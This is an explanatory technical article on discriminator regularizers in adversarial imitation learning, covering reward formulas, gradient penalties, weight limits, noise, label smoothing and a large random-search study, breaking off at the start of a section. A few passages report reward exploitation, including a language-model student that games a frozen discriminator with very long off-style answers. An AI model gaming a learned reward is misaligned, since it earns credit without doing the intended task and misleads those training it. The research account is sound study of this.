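# Comparing Discriminator Regularizers in Adversarial Imitation Learning: What the Ablation Studies Show

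## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and why it is regularized

Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) is a family of machine-learning methods that train an agent, often a simulated robot, to behave like an expert. The training data are demonstrations, which record the situations the expert met (states) and what the expert did in each (actions). Two neural networks train against each other. The policy picks the agent's actions, and the discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert. The policy's reward is a function of D and is higher when the discriminator misclassifies the policy's pairs as the expert's. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL, 2016), adapting the two-network setup of generative adversarial networks.

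AIL needs no hand-written reward and works with few demonstrations. Behavioural cloning, a simpler method, fits the expert's actions by supervised learning, but it tends to drift from the expert's behaviour because small errors early in an episode lead the agent into situations that no demonstration covers. AIL's weak point is the discriminator, because a classifier that separates expert from learner too well makes a poor reward. Implementations therefore commonly add a regularizer, which changes the discriminator's loss, weights, inputs or labels to stop it from fitting its data too closely.

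Researchers disagree about how much the choice of regularizer matters. In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) concluded that a penalty on the discriminator's gradient was necessary in the setting they studied. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They found that dropout and weight decay, which are common in supervised learning, often did about as well, and that easy tasks needed no explicit regularizer. Both results depend on what happens to the discriminator's output once it becomes a reward.

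### The training loop

AIL repeats three steps.

1. **Collect experience.** The current policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores the resulting state-action pairs.
2. **Update the discriminator.** The algorithm draws a batch of expert pairs and a batch of policy pairs and takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln D over the expert pairs plus the average of −ln(1 − D) over the policy pairs.
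3. **Update the policy.** A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward, with the reward computed from D.

Researchers use the environment's own reward only to evaluate the policy, not to train it. They measure the policy by its true return, which is the sum of that reward over an episode.

Suppose a pair makes up a share p of the expert's data and a share q of the policy's. It contributes −p ln D − q ln(1 − D) to the loss, and this contribution is smallest when D = p/(p + q). The optimal discriminator therefore outputs 0.9 for a pair that the expert produces nine times as often as the policy. A sigmoid function converts the network's raw output, the logit h, into D, so at the optimum h = ln(p/q). In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) treat AIL as estimating the ratio p/q and then converting it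 into a reward.

*A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that if the policy comes to match the expert, p equals q and D is 0.5 on the data of both. A perfectly successful run thus ends with a discriminator that no longer ranks one behaviour above another. For a pair that neither the expert nor the policy has produced, p and q are both zero, so D can take any value there without changing the loss.

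### Three reward formulas

GAIL's usual reward is −ln(1 − D). Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a later variant, uses ln D − ln(1 − D), which is the logit of D. Some implementations use ln D. Suppose that D rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training for one state-action pair, such as a walking robot pushing off with its left foot.

| Reward | In terms of the logit h | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
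|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | ln(1 + e^h) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| ln D | −ln(1 + e^(−h)) | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | h | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Raising D from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the reward by 2.20 under both −ln(1 − D) and ln D. With −ln(1 − D), which GAIL uses, the reward rises by 0.59 as D goes from 0.1 to 0.5 and by 1.61 as it goes from 0.5 to 0.9. With ln D, the first half adds 1.61 and the second 0.59. So −ln(1 − D) offers the least guidance when the policy is bad, which is when the discriminator can most easily tell it from the expert.

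When training works, the logits may stay in a narrower range than the table covers. Chirra and colleagues trained policies on a miniature version of Space Invaders and found that most visited state-action pairs had logits between h = −1 and h = 0, or D between 0.27 and 0.5. A tail reached about h = −2, which they associate with random play. GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.13 at that value, and they suspect that this contributes to GAIL's noisy training.

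The sign of the reward also affects the agent's behavior. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The optimal discriminator for this policy has D = 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, which gives a reward of 0.69 under −ln(1 − D), and D = 2/3 for the final step, which gives 1.10. The step back gives zero reward because the expert never takes it. With a discount of 1 percent per step, the total reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's route. A reward that is never negative can therefore encourage the agent to delay reaching the goal. With ln D, the reward is negative at every step, so an agent that can end the episode by falling over may gain by doing so.

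Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to let the discriminator assign a reward to the state that follows the end of an episode (the "absorbing state"). Orsini and colleagues tested it on tasks where episodes vary in length. The reward −ln(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without the remedy, but adding it removed that advantage. This matters when comparing regularizers, because if a robot stays upright mainly because every step gives a positive reward, its score is weak evidence of the discriminator's quality.

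### Flat rewards, spikes and the critic

The expert's data and the policy's data rarely overlap, and when they don't, nothing in the cross-entropy loss stops the discriminator from becoming ever more certain. Blondé and colleagues gave their agents at most ten demonstrations and kept one state-action pair in twenty, or about 50 per demonstration. On their hardest task, a simulated humanoid, that leaves at most about 500 points, each with 393 coordinates. A flexible network can easily separate so few points from whatever the policy produces. With camera images, it may be able to separate them by a difference in lighting alone, without using the behaviour, as Xu and Denil (2019) point out in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*.

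For example, a cart on a track should park at the 1-metre mark. All the expert's data lie at the mark, and the untrained policy's data lie between 0 and 0.5 metres. Let the discriminator's logit be a straight line that crosses zero at 0.75 metres. If the line rises by 4 per metre, the reward, −ln(1 − D), is 0.05 at the start of the track, 0.31 at half a metre and 1.31 at the mark. Reinforcement learning can follow this gradual increase to the mark. But if the line rises by 40 per metre, the reward is below 0.0001 everywhere the policy has been and 10 at the mark.

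Both discriminators classify every point correctly, but the steep one has the lower loss (0.00005 against 0.31 at each of the two closest points), so training drives the network towards it. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest rate at which its output can change per unit of distance. In this example, that constant alone determines whether the reward is usable. Many common regularizers keep it small, some by design and others, Blondé and colleagues argue, as a side effect.

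Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, describe the flat case, in which a perfect discriminator makes low predictions on all of the policy's samples and the reward becomes zero or constant. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes the spiky case, in which a discriminator that is overconfident early in training can score poor transitions near 1, causing bursts of reward and unstable updates. Implementations usually cap the reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) gives the standard method, which replaces 1 − D with a small constant ε whenever it falls below ε, so that the reward cannot exceed ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁸ the maximum is still 18.4, eight times the reward at D = 0.9. Orsini and colleagues saw small gains from tighter clipping for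 −ln(1 − D) and none for ln D or the AIRL reward.

Spikes do more harm in some learners than in others. On-policy methods learn from new experience and then discard it, while off-policy methods store experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This reuse let Kostrikov and colleagues cut the number of interactions with the environment by a factor of ten on average. Their algorithm recomputes the reward of a stored transition with the latest discriminator each time the transition is sampled. Another network, the critic, estimates the value of each state-action pair, which is the discounted sum of rewards expected to follow it. The critic is trained to match the immediate reward plus its own current estimate for the next pair, so it can learn before the episode ends. This is called bootstrapping.

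A spike in the reward for a state-action pair sets off what Blondé and colleagues call an overfitting cascade. The critic's estimate for that pair spikes too, and because that estimate is part of the training target for the previous pair, the error spreads backwards along the trajectory. With a discount factor of 0.99, a spurious reward of 10 still adds about 9 to the estimated value ten steps earlier. The policy update then moves towards actions with high estimated value and can settle on a narrow peak where the neighbouring actions are worthless. A learner that averages the returns of whole episodes is less affected, because one spurious reward among hundreds changes the return only slightly.

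The reward also keeps changing while the critic is fitting it. Diwan and colleagues plotted the adversarial reward around one fixed state in an L-shaped maze and found that it was jagged and changed from one training epoch to the next. Rescaling does not solve this. When Blondé and colleagues normalized the returns with running statistics, performance did not improve on any task and fell significantly on two, Hopper and Walker2d. They attribute this to the statistics still reflecting rewards from long-outdated discriminators.

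### Stability and exploitation are separate problems

Training is stable when the joint training of policy and discriminator reliably reaches good behaviour, without collapse or oscillation. Flat rewards, spikes and moving targets all threaten this stability. A learned reward can also fail while training runs smoothly. In reward exploitation, a policy earns high learned reward through the reward model's errors while its true return stays low or falls. The errors that matter most are off-support, in states outside the region that the discriminator's training data cover. Xu and Denil present these two failures as opposites, with too little reward everywhere in the first and far too much across large unlabelled regions in the second. However, they describe the second in reward models trained on human scores rather than in discriminators.

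The cart shows that fixing one problem can leave the other untouched. If the gentle discriminator keeps its slope of 4 and the track extends to a wall at 3 metres, there are no data beyond the mark to lower the logit. It reaches 9 at the wall, where the reward is 9.0, compared with 1.31 at the mark. A policy trained on this reward would get a clear, steady signal all the way and would reliably end up against the wall, with a true return of zero. A stricter limit on the slope lowers both rewards but still leaves the higher one at the wall. With a slope of 1, the reward is 2.35 at the wall and 0.83 at the mark. A real network might level off or turn down past the mark, but neither the data nor a limit on the slope determines whether it does.

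### Co-trained and frozen rewards

In ordinary AIL, the cart would not stay at the wall for long, because the discriminator that provides the reward is continually updated on the current policy's data. Once the cart exploits the discriminator's error by reaching 3 metres, the next batch of policy data includes positions near 3 metres. The expert data has none, so the optimal value of D there becomes zero and the reward collapses.

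The repair is only partial, because a discriminator trained on new data can lose what it learned from old data. Suppose the next discriminator is trained only on the cart at the wall and the expert at the mark. A straight line that falls by 4 per metre and crosses zero at 2 metres separates them. Its logit at the start of the track is 8, twice the value at the mark, so the cart rolls back to the start. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a smaller student model learns to imitate the text of a larger teacher. If the student's bad answers shift from hallucinations to unhelpful refusals, a discriminator trained only on fresh answers gets little signal about hallucinations, and they can return.

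Their fix fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier in training. Scores on chat benchmarks were 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with fresh answers alone, and the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times. Off-policy AIL already does something similar because its replay buffer supplies data from many past versions of the policy. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers worked best for this purpose.

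With old data, the logit compares the expert with a mixture of past policies rather than the current one. In Ma and colleagues' worked example, the teacher gives the better of two answers 80 percent of the time and the current student 20 percent, so the rewards for the two answers differ by 2.77. If half the student data come from a period when the student gave the better answer half the time, the difference shrinks to 2.01, but the better answer still earns the higher reward. Kostrikov and colleagues could have corrected for the mixture by reweighting the stored data, but found that their algorithm worked well without it.

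If the reward is frozen while the policy trains, this correction never happens, and the cart keeps receiving 9.0 every time it hits the wall. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared a frozen discriminator with one trained alongside the policy. For the frozen version, they trained a student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, fixed it, and trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting this reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. The co-trained version showed no such behaviour over thousands of steps. The comparison isolates the effect of updating the reward, but it did not vary the regularizer, so it doesn't show whether a better-regularized discriminator could have been frozen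 without being exploited.

Freezing a reward can work if the reward is already sound over a wide enough region. Diwan and colleagues learn theirs from the expert's data alone, before any policy training. They add noise of several sizes to the demonstrations and train a network to score how close a sample lies to the originals, so the reward stays meaningful well away from the data. The noise has to be wide enough to cover the worst states the policy will reach. On simulated humanoid tasks such as walking and martial arts, the resulting policies performed comparably on several measures to those trained with Adversarial Motion Priors, a standard AIL method.

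## The regularizers and what each one constrains

In the cart example, the useful discriminator and the useless one differed only in slope, 4 per metre against 40. A regularizer can limit the slope directly, by penalizing it or by constraining the network's weights. It can also change the training inputs so that a steep discriminator no longer has the lowest loss. A third option is to change the labels or the loss function so that extreme logits no longer reduce the loss. The last column of the table gives the values that Orsini and colleagues sampled at random in their main experiment. They did not test label smoothing or input noise.

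| Regularizer | What it acts on | Strength settings | Values in the sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | Slope of the output at sampled inputs | Weight λ, target slope k | λ: 0.1, 1, 10; k: 0, 1 |
| Spectral normalization | Every weight matrix | Cap on each matrix's largest singular value | 1 |
| Weight decay | Every weight | Decay rate λ | 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 |
| Mixup | Inputs and labels together | Beta parameter α | 0.1, 0.4, 1 |
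| Dropout | Inputs and hidden units | Share r set to zero | Inputs: 0 to 75%; hidden: 25 to 75% |
| Input noise | Inputs | Standard deviation σ | None |
| Label smoothing | Labels | Size of the shift δ | None |
| Entropy bonus | Loss | Weight λ | 0.0003 to 0.3 |
| PUGAIL | Loss | Assumed share η, clipping threshold β | η: 0.25, 0.5, 0.7; β: 0, 0.7, ∞ |

### Gradient penalty

The discriminator's input gradient lists the slopes of its output along each input coordinate, and the norm of that gradient is the slope in the steepest direction. A gradient penalty adds this term to the loss, averaged over a set of inputs x̂:

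λ(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)²

Here f is the discriminator's output, k is the target slope, and λ is the weight on the penalty for missing the target. With k = 1 and λ = 10, a slope of 4 adds 90 to the loss and a slope of 1.1 adds 0.1. Researchers usually set k to 1, which penalizes slopes far from 1 in either direction, or to 0, which penalizes every nonzero slope.

With k = 1, the formula also penalizes a discriminator for being too flat, which a Lipschitz bound allows. The one-sided version, λ·max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − k)², penalizes only gradient norms above k. Blondé and colleagues tried both versions, got similar results overall, and kept the two-sided one. With k = 0, the two versions are identical because a norm is never negative.

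The gradient penalty comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones. In theory, one variant, the Wasserstein GAN, requires the discriminator's Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. The first version clipped every weight to a fixed range, which limits the discriminator's slope only loosely and, as Blondé and colleagues recount, can distort the optimization. WGAN-GP later replaced the clipping with the gradient penalty, which adds computation because each training step must differentiate a gradient.

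Three forms of the penalty differ in where they evaluate the slope.

- **WGAN-GP** draws an expert pair x, a policy pair x̃ and a random number ε between 0 and 1, and evaluates the slope at x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃. The points therefore lie on straight lines between expert data and policy data.
- **DRAGAN**, a GAN variant by Naveen Kodali and colleagues, keeps the target k, as the formula in the documentation of the software library TorchGAN shows, but evaluates the slope at real samples with random noise added. In imitation learning these would be points scattered around the demonstrations.
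- **The simplified penalty**, or R1, evaluates the slope at the real samples themselves and sets k to 0. The online notes *gradient penalty* write it as (γ/2)‖∇D(x)‖², so γ/2 plays the part of λ.

On the cart's track, WGAN-GP samples points across the whole stretch from 0 to 1 metre, including the empty half-metre where the logit has to rise. DRAGAN samples around the 1-metre mark and R1 samples exactly at it, so a flexible network could satisfy R1 by being flat at the mark and rising sharply at 0.75 metres. None of the three penalties evaluates the slope near the wall at 3 metres unless DRAGAN's noise is very large. Blondé and colleagues treat the sampling distribution as a separate setting and compare several choices experimentally.

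The theoretical justification for WGAN-GP's straight lines applies only to the Wasserstein loss. Blondé and colleagues and Orsini and colleagues both train with cross-entropy, so the case for using the lines in their work is practical. The penalty also guarantees nothing between the sampled points, so Blondé and colleagues refer to local Lipschitz continuity, a bound that holds in neighbourhoods of the points where they apply the penalty.

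### The slope of the probability or of the logit?

The formula leaves open whether f is the probability D or the logit h. For a Wasserstein GAN the question doesn't arise, because its discriminator has no sigmoid and D is simply the raw output. An AIL discriminator has both. The chain rule relates their slopes:

‖∇D‖ = D(1 − D)·‖∇h‖

The factor D(1 − D) is the slope of the sigmoid. It peaks at 1/4, when D = 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as D approaches 0 or 1. A probability slope of 1 therefore requires a logit slope of at least 4, and usually much more.

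| D | Sigmoid slope D(1 − D) | Logit slope at which D has a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 101 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 1,001 |

The difference can reverse a penalty's effect. R1 uses k = 0 and evaluates the slope at the 1-metre mark. There the gentle discriminator has D = 0.73, so its probability has a slope of 0.79 per metre and the squared slope is 0.62. The steep discriminator has a logit of 10, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so its probability has a slope of 0.0018 per metre and the squared slope is about 0.000003. A penalty on the probability is therefore almost 200,000 times smaller for the steep discriminator, which is useless, than for the gentle one, which is useful. If the logit is a straight line crossing zero at 0.75 metres, this penalty grows with the line's slope up to about 6 per metre, then shrinks. A penalty on the logit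 is 16 for the gentle line and 1,600 for the steep one.

Sampling between the data sets, as WGAN-GP does, fixes much of this problem because some of the points land where D is changing. Between 0.5 and 1 metre, the squared slope of the probability averages 0.86 for the gentle line and 13.3 for the steep one. The steep line now correctly has the larger value, but the ratio is about 16 to 1, compared with 100 to 1 for the logit.

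A target of k = 1 also means something different for a logit than for a probability. Suppose an expert pair and a policy pair lie 10 units apart. A logit that rises by 1 per unit differs by 10 between them, which is a confident but ordinary classification. A probability can rise by at most 1 in total, so its average slope along the line between the pairs is at most 0.1. To have a gradient norm of 1 everywhere on that line, D would have to rise and fall along it or slope steeply in directions perpendicular to it.

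Whether the penalty limits the slope of the logit or of the probability D also determines how it constrains the reward, since the policy receives a reward computed from D rather than D itself. If the logit's slope stays below some limit, so do the slopes of all three reward formulas, because the slope of −ln(1 − D) is D times the logit's slope, the slope of ln D is (1 − D) times it, and the AIRL reward is the logit. Limiting the probability's slope does not put a fixed limit on the reward's slope. Blondé and colleagues show that if D has a slope of at most k, the slope of −ln(1 − D) is at most k/(1 − D) and that of ln D is at most k/D. For k = 1, the first bound is 1.1 at D = 0.1, 2 at D = 0.5 and 10 at D = 0.9, while the second is 10, 2 and 1.1 at the same values of D.

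They take this as a reason to prefer −ln(1 − D). Its bound is tightest early in training, when the policy's pairs score near 0, and loosens as the policy improves. They also expect the policy's scores to settle around 0.5, where the bound is still modest. This reasoning covers only the pairs the policy already visits. Near the expert's data, D can stay close to 1 until the policy gets there, so the bound can be loose where the policy has to follow the reward's slope to reach the expert.

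Published formulas do not reliably show which penalty a study used. Orsini and colleagues print the penalty with D, then state that their implementation takes the gradient of the logit. Blondé and colleagues also print it with D, but they define D as the output of a sigmoid and treat it as a probability when they analyze reward slopes. As described, the two groups tested different penalties, although Blondé and colleagues' code may also differ from their printed formula. The difference matters when comparing penalty weights. With k = 0, a weight of 1 on the squared logit slope equals a weight of 16 on the squared probability slope where D = 0.5, and a weight of about 10,000 where D = 0.99.

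### Limits on the weights

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Implementations estimate this value by power iteration, repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by W and its transpose and rescaling it each time, until it points in the direction that W stretches most. Orsini and colleagues call the divisor the highest eigenvalue in their appendix, but only square matrices have eigenvalues, and even a square matrix's largest eigenvalue can differ from its largest singular value. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with a 10 in its upper right corner and zeros elsewhere has 0 as its only eigenvalue, but its largest singular value is 10.

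A network's slope cannot exceed the product of its layers' stretch factors and the steepest slopes of its activation functions. If every weight matrix has a stretch factor of 1 and the activations are ReLUs, whose slope is at most 1, the logit's slope is at most 1 for every input, including those at the far end of the cart's track, where no gradient penalty has been evaluated.

The cap depends on the activation function, as Orsini and colleagues note. Their sweep sampled from six activations and from one to three hidden layers. A sigmoid hidden layer has a slope of at most 1/4, so the same normalization caps the logit's slope at 1/4 with one such layer and at 1/64 with three. The true slope can also be well below the cap. If the first layer stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.1, and the second layer uses only the direction stretched by 0.1, the network has a slope of 0.1 even though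 both matrices have a largest singular value of 1.

Capping the logit's slope at 1 is strict when expert and policy data are close together. The cart's mark is half a metre from the nearest policy data, so the logits at those two points can differ by at most 0.5. If the logit is zero midway between them, D rises only from 0.44 at the policy data to 0.56 at the mark, and the reward −ln(1 − D) rises from 0.58 to 0.83. If position were measured in centimetres, the gap would be 50 units, and the same cap would hardly constrain the discriminator.

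Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step without fixing a maximum. The version in the sweep is AdamW, in which each weight w changes by

w ← w − a(g + λw)

where a is the learning rate and g is the loss gradient after Adam, the optimizer, has rescaled it. The older method adds the sum of squared weights to the loss. Adam then divides the resulting gradient by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with large gradients decay less than intended. AdamW is "decoupled" because it applies the shrinkage outside that division.

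The weights shrink at a rate of aλ per step. With a learning rate of 0.00003, a weight that receives no gradient from the data halves in about 2,300 steps if λ = 10 and about 2.3 million if λ = 0.01. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses λ = 0.01 for a discriminator that compares a robot arm's joint positions with those of a more capable teacher policy. It also clips the gradient at 10. Clipping limits the size of each update to the weights, unlike a gradient penalty, which limits how fast the discriminator's output changes with its input.

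### Mixtures, noise and missing inputs

Mixup blends the two classes. It draws an expert pair x, a policy pair x̃ and a weight ε from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and trains the discriminator on x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃ with this loss:

−ε ln D(x̂) − (1 − ε) ln(1 − D(x̂))

In Orsini and colleagues' version, the discriminator trains only on blended pairs. The parameter α controls how thoroughly they are blended. At α = 1, every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely. At α = 0.1, about 81 percent of draws fall within 0.1 of 0 or 1, so most blends are nearly pure expert or nearly pure policy data.

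Mixup samples the same straight lines as WGAN-GP, but it specifies the value of D along them, while WGAN-GP constrains the slope. If a blend could have come from only one pair of points, which is typical in high dimensions, the loss is lowest when D = ε. The best discriminator then rises in a straight line from 0 at the policy's point to 1 at the expert's. Its slope is one divided by the distance between the points, so it is 2 per metre for a cart at 0.5 m and an expert at 1 m, but 100 per metre if they are a centimetre apart. Mixup constrains the probability, so the logit of an exact solution would still grow without limit in magnitude at the two ends.

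Input noise replaces the input x with x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Under squared error, small noise has nearly the same effect as a gradient penalty. Blondé and colleagues derive this from the loss C(x) = (y − f(x))² for a label y.

1. Expand the noisy loss C(x + ξ) around x, up to second order in ξ.
2. Average over the noise. The first-order terms vanish because ξ has mean zero. Products of two different coordinates vanish because they are independent, and each squared coordinate averages σ². What remains is C(x) plus σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of C.
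3. Write those second derivatives in terms of f. The average noisy loss is then approximately

C(x) + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² − σ²(y − f(x))·Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ²

The middle term is a gradient penalty with k = 0 and λ = σ², evaluated at the data points. (The condensed formula in the paper has C(x) where y − f(x) belongs.) The last term can be positive or negative, and it vanishes if f(x) equals the average label at x, because y − f(x) then averages zero. Blondé and colleagues rely on an earlier result that allows this term to be dropped when the noise is small relative to the distance over which f bends. If f is a straight line, its second derivatives are zero and the equivalence is exact for noise of any size.

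Blondé and colleagues derive this for the critic, which trains on squared error. Their agents use target policy smoothing, which adds noise to the action when computing the critic's training target. By the argument above, this amounts to a gradient penalty on the critic, but only along the action coordinates. Their agents still needed a penalty on the discriminator.

The discriminator trains on cross-entropy, so the same three steps instead give a penalty of (σ²/2)·D(1 − D)·‖∇h‖², plus a term that again vanishes when D matches the average label. The factor D(1 − D) weakens the penalty wherever the discriminator is confident. For the steep cart discriminator, this factor is 0.00005 at the mark, so slight noise would do little to flatten a classifier that is already too sharp.

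Larger noise works differently, by making the two data sets overlap. If all of the cart's policy data is at 0.5 metres and all of the expert's is at 1 metre, and noise with standard deviation σ is added to both, the best possible logit is exactly a straight line that crosses zero at 0.75 metres and has a slope of 0.5/σ². Noise of 35 centimetres produces the gentle slope of 4, and noise of 11 centimetres produces the steep slope of 40. The reward stays usable only if the noise is a large fraction of the gap between expert and policy, which is well outside the range where the small-noise argument applies.

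Dropout sets each input coordinate or hidden unit to zero with probability r during training. Standard implementations divide the surviving values by 1 − r to keep the average unchanged. If a discriminator relies on a single input coordinate to tell expert data from policy data, such as one that records the lighting, dropout removes that coordinate from a fraction r of the training examples, and the discriminator has to use other coordinates for those examples.

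Dropout on inputs adds noise that scales with the input. For a linear function with weights wᵢ and squared error, dropout at rate r adds exactly r/(1 − r)·Σᵢ wᵢ²xᵢ² to the average loss. Gaussian noise with standard deviation |xᵢ|·√(r/(1 − r)) on each coordinate would add the same penalty. At r = 0.5, this standard deviation equals the coordinate's magnitude. A coordinate at zero gets no noise, so after normalization, dropout does not perturb coordinates that are at their average value.

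### Changes to the labels and the loss

Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. Zhu and Wang use 0.9 for the teacher's data and 0.1 for the student's, a shift of δ = 0.1. For a pair that makes up a share p of the expert's data and a share q of the policy's, the best D becomes

(p(1 − δ) + qδ)/(p + q)

which lies between 0.1 and 0.9 however well the data separate. The logit then stays between −2.20 and 2.20 at the optimum.

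Blondé and colleagues smooth only the expert's labels, drawing each one at random between 0.7 and 1.2. The average label is 0.95, so for a pair that only the expert produces, the best D is 0.95 and the best logit is 2.94. Forty percent of the labels exceed 1, and the loss on a single example with such a label has no minimum because it keeps falling as D approaches 1. Only averaging over many draws keeps the logit near 2.94. The policy's labels stay at 0, so nothing stops the logit from falling indefinitely for pairs that only the policy produces.

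Label smoothing limits how high the logit can go, but not how steeply it rises. A discriminator can jump from D = 0.1 to D = 0.9 within a centimetre of track and still reach its lowest possible loss. The reward −ln(1 − D) is then 0.11 everywhere the policy has been and 2.30 at the mark. Smoothing therefore removes the spike in the reward, but the reward is as flat as before across the region the policy has to cross.

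An entropy bonus rewards uncertainty by adding λ(D ln D + (1 − D) ln(1 − D)) to the loss. The bracketed term is lowest, at −0.69, when D = 0.5, and rises to 0 as D approaches 0 or 1. For a pair that only the expert produces, the combined loss is lowest where λhD = 1, with h the logit. At the largest weight in the sweep, λ = 0.3, the logit settles at about 3.4, comparable to its value under label smoothing. At λ = 0.03 it settles at 33, so the discriminator can become extremely confident before the bonus stops the logit from growing. Like label smoothing, the bonus does not constrain the slope between the two data sets.

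The positive-unlabeled loss of Xu and Denil, which Orsini and colleagues call PUGAIL, addresses a different fault. As the policy improves, some of its behaviour is as good as the expert's, and ordinary training still labels all of it as non-expert. PUGAIL assumes that a share η of the policy's data is expert-like and corrects for it:

η·E_expert[−ln D] + max(−β, E_policy[−ln(1 − D)] − η·E_expert[−ln(1 − D)])

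E_expert and E_policy are averages over the expert and policy data. The subtraction removes the expert-like share from the negative examples, and β limits how far below zero the difference can go.

With no limit (β = ∞), the best D is ηp/q if q is larger than ηp. If η = 0.7 and the policy matches the expert, D is 0.7 instead of 0.5. But if the policy produces a pair less than 0.7 times as often as the expert does, the loss keeps falling as D approaches 1. For a pair that the policy never produces, the loss is −ηp·h, which falls at a constant rate as the logit h grows, whereas ordinary cross-entropy levels off. So when the data barely overlap, as is usual early in training, the unlimited version pushes the expert's logits up harder than training without a regularizer would.

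A finite β changes this. The term E[−ln(1 − D)] is the average of GAIL's reward, so the difference in the formula is the policy's average reward minus η times the expert's. With β = 0, the policy's data stop lowering D once their average reward falls below η times the expert's. The remaining term, η·E_expert[−ln D], keeps raising D at the expert's data but levels off.

### Indirect smoothing

Dropout, weight decay and mixup were not designed to bound a discriminator's slope, yet they did well in Orsini and colleagues' sweep. This seemed to weaken the case for Lipschitz continuity. In a revision of their paper, published in *Machine Learning* in 2022, Blondé and colleagues argue that these methods also smooth the discriminator, though less directly than gradient penalties and spectral normalization. On this view the sweep supports their thesis, because the explicit methods performed best and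 the methods that matched them also smooth the discriminator.

The argument is strongest for weight decay, because a matrix with small entries cannot stretch a vector much, so shrinking all the weights lowers the upper bound on the network's slope. Blondé and colleagues discuss decay in the last layer only, citing a result that this controls the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. That holds only if the earlier layers stay fixed. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the last layer's weights and doubling those of the layer before leaves the output unchanged. Decay on every layer, as in AdamW, prevents this, but fitting the data still works against the decay, and the slope at which the two balance has no preset limit.

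Blondé and colleagues cite a result that dropout at rate r multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. This result assumes the weights stay the same, but training can enlarge them to compensate, and implementations that divide the surviving values by 1 − r already cancel the factor. The argument that treats dropout as noise is stronger, because for a linear function under squared error, dropout is exactly equivalent to a weighted penalty on the squared slopes. That derivation doesn't carry over to a deep network trained with cross-entropy and with half or more of its inputs dropped, so the argument is only an analogy there.

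Of these regularizers, mixup is the least like a Lipschitz constraint. Blondé and colleagues describe it as data augmentation that makes the network nearly invariant to small, deliberate changes in the input. In the sweep's version, the label changes along with the input, so the discriminator learns to vary steadily between expert and policy rather than stay constant. Its slope is gentle when the two are far apart and steep when they are close, whereas a Lipschitz constraint applies the same limit to the slope in both cases.

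The argument also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Orsini and colleagues ranked the regularizers by the true return of the trained policies, which doesn't reveal the discriminator's slope, because two discriminators with quite different slopes can train equally good policies. One could test the explanation by measuring whether discriminators trained with dropout, weight decay and mixup have smaller input gradients than an unregularized discriminator in the cases where the regularizer improves the policy.

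## The random-search sweep: design and ranking of the regularizers

A regularizer that helps at one learning rate, network size or reward formula may do nothing at another, so a test at a single setting can mislead. Orsini and colleagues therefore wrote one AIL program with more than 50 adjustable settings, drew each setting at random for every training run, and compared groups of runs that used different regularizers. Because the draws are independent, the groups differ on average only in the regularizer.

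### Tasks and demonstrations

The agents trained on ten simulated tasks. Five are locomotion tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of benchmarks: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. The other five use Adroit, a simulated five-fingered hand, in three environments where it turns a pen to a target orientation, opens a door or hammers a nail. Trained reinforcement learning agents supplied demonstrations for all eight environments. The door and hammer environments each count as a second task with demonstrations by a human operator. Orsini and colleagues left out the human data for the pen because they consist of a single, very long recording.

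Each task had 11 demonstrations, and the discriminator saw only every twentieth state-action pair. A full Gym episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 11 full episodes leave about 550 pairs. The agent's door and hammer episodes last 200 steps, and 11 demonstrations of that length would leave 110 pairs. The subsampling is deliberate, because these tasks are easier to imitate from complete demonstrations.

### Two rounds of random search

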